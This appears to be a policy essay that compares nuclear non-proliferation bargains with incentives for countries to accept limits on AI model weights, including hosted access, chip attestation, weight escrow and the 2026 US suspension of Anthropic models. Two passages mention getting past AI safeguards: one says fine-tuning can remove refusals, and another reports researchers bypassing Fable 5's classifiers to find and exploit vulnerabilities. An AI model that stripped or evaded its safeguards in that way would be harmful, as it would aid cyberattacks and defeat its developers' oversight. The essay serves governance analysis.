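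The programme spreads modest sums across many countries. In 2023, the IAEA reports, 150 countries and territories took part through more than 1,100 projects. The programme's fund received €91.3 million that year, and donors gave another €30.7 million. That comes to about €800,000 for each participant, while a single large power reactor costs several billion euros. The target for the fund rose to €96 million in 2024, when 111 of the IAEA's 177 members paid their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Contributions to this fund are voluntary, while the dues that pay for inspectors are compulsory, a difference developing countries have long complained about.

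The process is also slow. In its guidelines, the IAEA asked governments to submit outlines by 31 May 2026 for projects in 2028 and 2029, and advised them to plan around what they had received in the previous cycle. Any IAEA member can take part, even if it hasn't joined the NPT. Pakistan has had well over a hundred projects without signing the treaty, so the programme is a weak reward for giving up the bomb.

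A country that wants a nuclear power station needs a supplier government. The US can't export reactors, their critical parts or their fuel until it has a framework agreement with the buyer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025) explains. Congress reviews each of these "123 agreements", named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires them. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, a defence of the American approach, lists the standard conditions. The buyer promises peaceful use, accepts IAEA safeguards and physically protects the material. It may not enrich American uranium, extract plutonium from it or pass it to anyone else without American consent.

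Some buyers have promised more. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to make nuclear fuel at all, a condition that supporters call the "Gold Standard". Taiwan later accepted it too. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, the State Department seemed almost embarrassed by the success, and one senior official said she disliked the term "Gold Standard". The Emirates benefited from the exchange. South Korean companies built four reactors at Barakah, which now produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

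### How suppliers narrowed the offer

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor from Canada with heavy water from the US. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The exporting countries saw that such a promise was not enough. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, met in London the following year and began working out common rules for nuclear exports. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments.

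The NSG's guidelines are not a treaty, and buyers have no vote on them, but they matter a great deal because most major suppliers are members. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) counts twelve countries that make fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor, and eleven of them belong to the NSG. The five countries that build most of the world's reactors are also members.

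In the 1970s the US set out to stop its allies from selling the most sensitive nuclear plants, those that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). It objected to planned sales to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Miller finds that it blocked each one at least in part or got stricter safeguards attached. In 1978 the US made its exports conditional on safeguards at every nuclear facility in the buyer's country, including those that used no American supplies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992 and waived it for India in 2008.

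In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the NSG's members to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that didn't already have a full-scale, working plant. Like the NPT, the proposal would have divided countries by date, this time within the non-nuclear group. Japan and the Netherlands would have kept their plants, while a latecomer with a perfect inspection record could never have bought one. The NSG didn't accept the proposal. Since 2011 its guidelines have instead set conditions that a country can meet, requiring buyers to be NPT members in good standing and to accept wider inspections, with an allowance for Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other.

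Even when a buyer qualifies, the 2011 guidelines say suppliers should sell it enrichment technology only in a form it can't copy, which the trade calls a black box. The buyer can own and run the plant, but its engineers don't learn how to build another.

### Is there a right to enrich?

The suppliers worry about enrichment because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. In natural uranium, about seven atoms in every thousand are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge plant removes the others. Ignoring losses, 1,000 atoms are reduced to about 156 at 4.5% uranium-235, which is reactor fuel, about 12 at 60%, and about eight at 90%, which is weapons grade. Most of the removal therefore happens early. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste has done about 70% of the work for a bomb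 by the time it has made reactor fuel, and nearly all of it by the time it reaches 60%.

Countries that think Article IV protects such a plant point to the word "production" and to the ban on discrimination. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, and nobody accuses them of breaking the treaty. At the 2010 review conference, the members also agreed to respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to disposing of used fuel.

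The American government reads Article IV more narrowly. It stressed in a statement to an earlier review conference, which appears as New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, that the right depends on peaceful purposes and on compliance with the rest of the treaty. It dismissed as "spurious" some countries' complaints that others were trying to halt their legitimate programmes. Supporters of this reading add that the article never mentions enrichment.

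It is hard to see how the treaty could forbid an inspected enrichment plant in one non-nuclear-weapon state while allowing it in another. But the freedom to enrich doesn't oblige any supplier to sell centrifuges. The harder problem is that the treaty doesn't specify who decides when a programme has stopped being peaceful. In practice the IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto.

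### Iran

Iran joined the NPT in 1970, when the shah's government was an American ally. The US had already supplied it with a research reactor, and a West German company began building a nuclear power station at Bushehr in 1975. Iran also lent France about $1 billion towards a uranium enrichment plant in return for a tenth of the plant's output.

After the 1979 revolution, the suppliers left. The new government had itself abandoned much of the programme at first, but when it later asked for its share of the French uranium, France refused. Russia finished one reactor at Bushehr, which began to supply electricity in 2011, about 36 years after construction started. So Iranian officials have a real grievance behind their argument that a country can't depend on foreign fuel.

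Iran secretly bought centrifuge designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002. Western governments and the IAEA believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, but Iran refused, citing its rights under Article IV of the NPT.

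A compromise in 2015 left the legal question open, because the United States let Iran enrich uranium without conceding that it had a right to. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and accept closer inspection, and other countries would lift sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later and was enriching to 60% by 2021. It is difficult to explain 60% enrichment as a search for reliable fuel, because the reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, which Russia supplies.

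The IAEA's director general reported on 31 May 2025 that Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material at three sites (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Two weeks later Israel attacked Iran, and the US joined. Their 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors were due to visit that plant for the first time on the day the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

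The US and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the US and Iran reached an initial deal. Officials quoted in the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) said Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the US would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. Iran would therefore give up years of enrichment work for relief that an American president could quickly withdraw. By November, diplomats were still trying to prevent another round of fighting, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

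Nobody outside Iran can account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA estimates is enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month but have not done so since June 2025. In September the EU accused Iran of suspending all cooperation with the agency, though inspectors did get into Bushehr a few days later. Iran told the IAEA in November that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed, but that it couldn't discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. On 19 November the US, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

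Iran built its own enrichment plants to be independent of suppliers, and its enemies bombed them. Its Bushehr plant, which relied on imported Russian fuel, fared better and was still running in November 2026. But that depended on Russia staying friendly, and the suppliers of the 1970s had not. Giving up enrichment did not keep the Emirates out of the war either. The IAEA's director general told the agency's board that a drone had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant on 17 May 2026, and that the plant had needed backup diesel generators.

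### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

If countries enrich uranium because they fear losing their fuel supply, one remedy is to guarantee it. In 2019 the IAEA opened its own reserve at Oskemen in eastern Kazakhstan, with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. The project cost about $150 million. Warren Buffett contributed a third through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and governments paid most of the rest.

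The IAEA's director general can release uranium to a member country only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its supply of fuel for a power station has broken down, and it can't find a replacement on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- It has a safeguards agreement that covers all its peaceful nuclear activities.
- Inspectors have found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the IAEA's board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.

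A country that draws on the bank pays the market price in advance. No country did so in the bank's first five years, but that doesn't prove it failed, because a reserve can reassure people without being used and the commercial market has worked well.

However, the bank stores uranium as a chemical compound, which must still be made into fuel rods that fit the customer's reactor. Only the dozen countries in Miller's count can do that for the usual type of reactor, so the uranium would be of little use if they had joined the boycott that caused the shortage. The safeguards condition could also exclude the countries most likely to lose their suppliers, which are those in a dispute with the West over inspections.

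When the board approved the bank in December 2010, 28 members voted for it, none voted against and six abstained. The six included Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had all built their own enrichment plants. Several developing countries suspected that guaranteed fuel would become a reason to deny them enrichment later. They had grounds for suspicion, because in the same 2004 speech Bush had offered reliable fuel to countries "so long as those states renounce enrichment and reprocessing". The board tried to address this fear by stating in its resolution for the Kazakh bank that countries would keep the right to make their own fuel.

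A similar argument arose over a plan for countries to lease their fuel-making sites to an international association. In a 2011 letter, *A Fuel Cycle Association Would Encourage and Reward Strong NPT Compliance*, the plan's inventors argued that members would lose no sovereignty beyond what any contract and the NPT already require. That is true in law, but a country that signs a contract because it has no other way to get fuel may not see it as voluntary.

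### Does peaceful help spread weapons?

Suppliers defend their restrictions by arguing that civilian help could aid a future weapons programme. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) strongly supports this argument. It examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann also described how civilian help contributed to the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

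Fuhrmann studied deals between governments, while Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in 2014, studied the IAEA's own projects, using records from 1972 to 2000. They focused on help with the fuel cycle, such as finding uranium, making fuel and designing reactors. For an otherwise average country, when the number of these projects rose from the mean of 0.7 to 4.1, the yearly chance of having a weapons programme also rose, from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country that otherwise matched Iran in 2000, the chance rose by 12 percentage points with a similar increase in projects. A former IAEA inspector told them that the uranium in Pakistan's bombs came from sources the agency's programme had helped to develop.

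But a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for this kind of help, so the projects may be a result of that ambition rather than a cause. Brown and Kaplow tested this by checking whether the help came before the decision to start a programme. With a three-year gap between the two, the link was statistically significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use. Their results also conflict with Fuhrmann's, because agreements between governments no longer had a clear effect once they accounted for the IAEA's help. Fuel-cycle projects took less than 6% of the IAEA's project spending in 2010, and even if the finding is right, it isn't a reason to oppose projects on radiotherapy or sterile flies.

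Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues criticized Fuhrmann in the same journal within a year, in *Correspondence* (2010). In his own research, Kroenig attributes the danger to a much narrower kind of help, such as bomb designs or enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Miller offers the most detailed evidence on the other side, though he studies power reactors instead of agreements. Of the countries that had a power reactor running or under construction between 1945 and 2009, 28 never pursued nuclear weapons. Among those that did pursue them after 1954, only Argentina had a working power reactor first, and historians doubt that it ever wanted a bomb.

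| Countries, 1954–2000 | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| No power reactor working | 0.25% |
| Power reactor working | 0.17% |
| No power reactor working or under construction | 0.20% |
| Power reactor working or under construction | 0.51% |

Wealth and industry seem to explain some of the difference between the last two figures, because richer and more industrial countries are more likely both to build reactors and to be capable of building bombs. Once Miller allowed for these factors, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In seven of the nine versions of his analysis, reactors were associated with a lower chance of a weapons programme, but none of the nine gave a clear result. Among countries that sought weapons, those with a nuclear energy programme succeeded only slightly more often, with four of nine succeeding compared with three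 of the eight without one.

He suggests two reasons. A nuclear energy programme attracts spies and inspectors, so a government that wants a bomb may do better without such a programme, as Israel and North Korea did. An energy programme also makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions, which can cut off its fuel.

Miller admits that rare events make his tests weak. They are very weak, since the 0.17% in the table is one case in 592 country-years. His results also don't address part of Fuhrmann's claim. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Miller also leaves out research reactors, such as the one that produced India's plutonium.

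Together, the studies support more concern about particular kinds of help than about nuclear energy in general. Fuel-making technology and the reactors best suited to producing plutonium deserve most of the concern. An inspected power station that runs on imported fuel seems much less dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* similarly finds the near-term threat from reactor sales "far from clear".

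### Four tests for a promise of access

The nuclear record suggests four questions to ask about any offer of technology in return for restraint: whether it is useful to the recipients, whether it will continue through a political dispute, whether it builds the recipients' own capacity, and whether it avoids spreading what the treaty forbids.

| Offer | Useful? | Reliable in a quarrel? | Builds capacity? | Avoids spreading weapons? |
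|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA health and farming projects | Yes, on a small scale | Fairly, though the money is voluntary | Yes, through training | Almost entirely |
| Imported power station and fuel | Yes, for countries that can afford it | Only while a supplier stays willing | For operators, but not for fuel-makers | Mostly, under inspection |
| Fuel bank | Only in an emergency | Not if the quarrel is over safeguards | No | Yes |
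| A country's own enrichment plant | Seldom worth the cost for a few reactors | Against a boycott, but not against bombs | Yes | No |

An offer of nuclear technology can be useful and still leave the recipient vulnerable if the supplier stops. Iran under the shah had contracts with some of the world's most advanced nuclear industries, but they were worth very little after 1979. A better promise would state in advance what allows a supplier to stop, and would let someone else make that decision. The fuel bank partly does both, which makes it a better design than its small size suggests.

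Capacity and safety are harder to reconcile, because the knowledge that would free a country from its suppliers is often the same knowledge it would need for a bomb. The NSG's black-box rule deals with this by withholding that knowledge from the customer. The IAEA's work in medicine and farming avoids the problem because skills such as radiotherapy are of little use in making a bomb. But developing countries want more than that. In June 2026 the G77 and China, who speak for most of them at the IAEA, asked for more opportunities to take part in international work on fusion energy, before the leading countries have a finished product to sell (G77 and China, 2026).

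## What could be offered in return for restraint on weights

A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still buy a nuclear power station. It is harder to find something as useful and safe to offer a country that accepts limits on AI model weights, because the limits may block publication of the model its hospitals want.

### Why AI has no equivalent of a reactor

Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that it is difficult to share AI for peaceful use only, because AI has no separate peaceful "mode". A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. By contrast, a customer can run imported fuel through a light-water reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the US has such arrangements with nearly 50 countries.

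Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. France extracts plutonium from used fuel for use in its power stations, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. But a supplier can sell a reactor and keep the enrichment plant at home. A developer can't separate civilian from dangerous uses of model weights in this way, because even if it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

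A provider can separate harmful uses from harmless ones fairly well as long as it keeps the weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, both released in June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer networks. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. To be safe, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well. The company doesn't think anyone can make such safeguards perfect, but it can repair them when somebody finds a way round.

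Anyone who offers something in return for restraint on weights has to either keep some control over how people use the model or offer something other than the model.

### Chips for Peace

Researchers usually call such offers benefit sharing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is the proposal closest to the nuclear bargain. Under it, the US and its democratic allies would lead a group of states that would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and keep chips and high-risk models away from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for accepting the other two commitments.

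O'Keefe would let recipients choose what they receive. His list includes subsidised access to models, help tailoring them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for a country's use, training and cash. He also wants recipients to help design the whole agreement from the start, because many people in developing countries think the IAEA's programmes fell short of what they promised.

He warns that if a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received, the sharing would undermine the restraint it was meant to secure. His plan would therefore cut off states that broke the rules. Recipients have the opposite worry, that the supplier will cut them off even if they follow the rules. Satisfying both sides is hard because a supplier that can punish a country for breaking the rules can also punish one that has only displeased it.

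### Guaranteed hosted access

A supplier could guarantee hosted access. Users can build applications on a hosted model and sometimes fine-tune it through the provider's service, within the provider's rules. The provider can end the service, and so can the cloud company that runs it or the government of the country where either is based.

This offer handles the separability problem best. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends "structured access", in which the provider limits how far customers can change the model's behaviour and enforces rules about its use. *Sharing the AI Windfall* likewise suggests that the US could offer monitored access to private models to win agreement to international deals.

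A guarantee of access is of little use to people who can't afford to use the model. Dennis and colleagues found that a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also pay part of the bill, as donors already do for vaccines. But a lower price would do little for the roughly one-third of the world's people who have no reliable internet connection.

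The price per use has been falling quickly, so part of this problem may go away without intervention. Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the market will spread AI anyway, making benefit sharing redundant. When they wrote, most countries could use most leading models, and anyone could download models close to the best. A weight limit would end those downloads and remove some of the competition that has kept prices down.

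### Supervised copies in the recipient's own data centre

A supplier could instead put a copy of the model in the recipient's country and restrict what people there can do with it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends something like this for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The US would keep helping them build secure data centres, with safeguards to prevent them from overtaking it in computing power.

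Gomes relies on the chips for supervision. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. In such an arrangement, the supplier would send the weights in encrypted form. The chip would produce a signed report of the software it was running, a step called attestation, and would receive the key only if the report showed an approved program with its safeguards in place. The recipient could then use the model in its own building but couldn't copy the file or train the refusals away.

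Sensitive data could stay in the country, and local engineers would learn to run a large system. They could also adapt the model if the approved software allowed it. The danger is that the recipient has the machine and can take as long as it likes to attack it. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-resourced adversary, and a government with a data centre on its own soil is such an adversary. Older chips without these features would need human inspectors.

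Whether a local copy is more reliable than hosted access depends on who issues the keys needed to run it. If the chip must get a new key from a server in Virginia every month, the supplier can cut off the local copy almost as easily as hosted access, though the cutoff would take effect a few weeks later.

### Chips and computing time

Chips are the most flexible thing a supplier could offer, because the recipient can use them to run any model it has, adapt an old one or train its own. Several proposals make them the main reward for joining an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most capable AI. Any state that met the standard would qualify, so a country excluded at first could gain access later.

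The MIRI draft treaty offers something similar. Scher and colleagues expect that security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses would encourage countries to join, and they would reserve sanctions for those that needed stronger persuasion. At first, inspectors would check whether a site was running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant controls on the chips would later allow more uses with fewer inspections. But a country in what Lehdonvirta and his colleagues call the Compute Desert would gain little from permission to use chips it can't afford.

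Somebody would therefore have to pay, and Dennis and colleagues describe two ways to do it. Countries could jointly fund a shared pool of computing power, as they do the particle physics laboratory CERN, or developers in poorer countries could receive subsidies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) reports a more concrete idea from a September 2025 workshop. Participants wanted India to build an AI version of its public digital payment system. India would host multilingual models on its national supercomputers, give partner countries computing credits, and train their officials and developers.

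Cloud credits are much easier for a supplier to take back than physical chips, because a cloud company can cancel credits in seconds. A chip that is already in Nairobi is hard to recall, though its owner will need spare parts and, after a few years, a replacement.

Chips are also useless without people who know how to use them. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 report that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India had stayed there. O'Keefe's worry is also strongest for chips, since a country with enough of them could train the kind of model that the treaty forbids anyone to publish. Cloud companies can look for signs of a forbidden training run on their own machines, but inspectors would have to check chips that the recipient holds.

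### Older and smaller models

A treaty could also let developers keep publishing some weights. Recipients could run and modify these as they liked, and no supplier could take them away. The separability problem would again apply in full, so the parties would have to limit publication to models they could accept anyone having.

One way to choose them is by a threshold. A limit on the most capable models needn't cover the small, efficient ones that the Oxford workshop asked for, which countries could adapt for health, farming and schools. The workshop also wanted the governments at India's AI summit in February 2026 to commit to open-weight models, and it gave Nigeria's N-ATLAS, a multilingual open-source model, as an example of what this can produce.

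The other way is a delay. A treaty could allow developers to publish any model's weights two years after its first release. Public models would stay about two years behind the newest ones, which is worse than today but better than a gap that grows every year. A delay helps most against hacking, because companies would have two years to repair the software flaws that a model can find. It helps less with biology, where a dangerous recipe may be just as dangerous two years later. So a model of any age should have to pass a safety test before publication, and some models might never pass.

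Both versions are also weak as offers because they permit publication without requiring it. OpenAI could still keep a ten-year-old model private. For the clause to guarantee something in return for restraint, the leading states would have to require publication or buy the rights.

The Oxford workshop also suggested borrowing from global health, where patent pools and cheaper licences for poor countries have helped to spread medicines. A patent on a drug stops other factories from making something whose recipe is already public, so a licence removes the main obstacle. Licensing would do less to widen access to a closed model, because its weights are secret and a licence to use the patented techniques behind it wouldn't include them.

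### Money and training

Money is the only offer to which the separability problem hardly applies, as long as nobody spends it on chips for a forbidden training run. Recipients can spend it on AI or on other needs, such as clean water. But the donor can cut the funding in its next budget. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

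Company promises may be no firmer. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI similarly began with a cap on investors' returns, with the surplus going to its nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues think such a promise should be legally binding from the start, because it is easy to promise profits that don't exist yet. Alternatively, a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends between countries. That seems more reliable, since the fund wouldn't need to ask for the money each year.

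Offering money in return for restraint also faces a moral objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventors draw on knowledge that people all over the world have built up together. If they are right, the leading states already owe the rest of the world a share of the benefits and can't fairly use that share to buy a concession. A negotiator might reply that the rest of the world would gain more from a deal the leading states might keep than from an obligation they are not meeting.

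Training is more durable than money because nobody can take back a skill once someone has learned it. But trained people can emigrate, so training works best alongside local jobs. Dennis and colleagues mention that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 were launching a laboratory in Nairobi to support local businesses that develop AI services, as part of a $1 billion programme in Kenya.

### The American AI Exports Program

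The US already has a scheme for spreading its AI abroad, but it is a sales programme. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, cloud services, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can help with loans, guarantees and other finance. Supporters of what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a strategy of control would find this reckless, because they think the risks of spreading powerful AI beyond a few close allies outweigh the benefits of selling it.

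A package like this could be very useful to a government that wants a working system and can pay for it. The contract determines what the buyer can adapt, and its engineers would at least learn to run a data centre. But the companies remain subject to American export controls, so Washington can interrupt the supply of new chips or hosted models. Not all American strategists want buyers to become independent, either. CNAS recommends offering useful applications abroad partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning that countries with good American applications will feel less need for powerful computers of their own.

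It is also unclear how much money the US can put behind the programme. Its Export-Import Bank, one of the lenders involved, approved nearly $8 million for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the record of a June 2026 workshop, reports that the government finds such tools hard to use effectively and that many people doubt it can run a complex strategy.

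A more basic flaw in offering the programme in return for a weight limit is that a country can already buy a package without promising anything about weights. To make the programme part of a bargain, the US would have to add something that ordinary customers don't get, such as a lower price or a guarantee against being cut off. Events in 2026 made the guarantee look more valuable than the lower price.

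### Who had access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't release it to the public. Instead it gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic then proposed raising the number to 120. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, the White House blocked this because it was worried about national security and whether there was enough computing power.

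ORF Middle East found that spring that no company from outside the US had publicly joined, though Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access, and the European Central Bank summoned risk officers from the banks it supervises. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national cybersecurity agency on 23 April. In Singapore, a minister told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access and shouldn't assume it would always get early access to such models.

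There was a good reason to limit access. Switzerland's financial regulator warned that uncontrolled release of models like Mythos would be a risk to the whole financial system. But the excluded countries lacked a published standard that a bank in Frankfurt or Mumbai could meet, and anyone to appeal to if a bank met that standard and was still refused.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)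 called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The US order did not exempt allies. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among the countries affected. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order also cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency. Some early testers of the older Mythos Preview kept their access, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos.

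Anthropic later explained that the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreigners an ability that they could get from a Chinese model.

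US organisations got their access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some of them, which the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) describes as "trusted" firms. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that exports of the models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign Glasswing partners.

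When the service came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models for testing. Foreign customers had no part in those talks, although the outcome affected them.

The damage was limited because the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The *Express Tribune*'s picture of universities losing a model they had already built into their work is therefore probably exaggerated. But foreign governments learned that the US could do this with one letter, no public evidence and no notice. At the Stanford workshop, held five days after the order, participants discussed fears that the US now had a "kill switch" for AI. They also judged that other countries often don't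 see the US as a credible long-term partner.

The next such order could be easier to give. In June, Anthropic had to cut off Americans too, which gave the government a domestic reason to settle the matter quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. A company with a good check could cut off foreigners without cutting off its American customers.

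### Making access harder to revoke

A customer with **several suppliers** can switch if one cuts it off, as long as its applications work with the others. The suppliers need to be in different countries. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A customer using OpenAI as a backup for Anthropic would therefore have had trouble getting the newest model from either. China is the obvious second source, and it is promoting its own international AI cooperation body. Many users have already diversified. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models handled over 45% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024.

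A limit on weights would weaken this protection. If Chinese developers could no longer publish their best weights, a customer who distrusts both Washington and Beijing would have to rely on a service that one of those governments could end.

Companies that buy important software sometimes have a third party hold a copy of the code in escrow, to be released if the seller fails them. A treaty could do the same with model weights. The developer would deposit an encrypted copy with an international body, and several institutions in different countries would each hold part of the key. If the provider ended the service for a reason the treaty didn't allow, the institutions could combine their parts and restart it.

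Whoever holds the deposited weights shouldn't release them to the customer, who could then strip out the safeguards. The weights would have to go to a supervised data centre with enough chips standing ready to take over the service. The nuclear fuel reserve in Kazakhstan has a similar limitation, since its uranium can't be used until someone makes it into fuel rods. The developer would also have to keep depositing new versions, and the deposit would be a major target for spies. Most importantly, the US would have to permit the export of the weights before any dispute began. A government that wants to keep the power to cut off customers has little reason to agree, so its willingness to allow the deposit would be a good test of its sincerity.

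An agreement could list the only acceptable reasons for ending access, require several months' notice and let an independent panel decide disputes. It would need an exception for emergencies, since a provider that discovers a dangerous flaw must be able to act the same day. The agreement could limit the exception to a few weeks and require the government to show its evidence to the panel. Anthropic asked for something similar at home in June, when it wrote that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

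Dennis and colleagues think potential recipients will doubt the leading states' promises because no court can compel a great power to keep them. A deposit of money that recipients could draw on after a breach would help. The treaty could also release a country from its own duties if its access was wrongly cut off, but this would only be a credible threat if the country had strong developers who wanted to publish weights.

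The Stanford workshop concluded that, without trust, assurances matter less than leverage. India has data that American companies want and Brazil has energy, but many countries have no comparable leverage. Even countries that have it may be able to use it only once, because their customers will then look for another source.

A model hosted inside the recipient country could keep running even if Washington told the supplier to cut it off, provided it didn't need regular permission from abroad. But the supplier then couldn't shut the model off for a recipient that had cheated. As a compromise, the international body could issue renewable permits that last long enough for the panel to hear an appeal before they expire.

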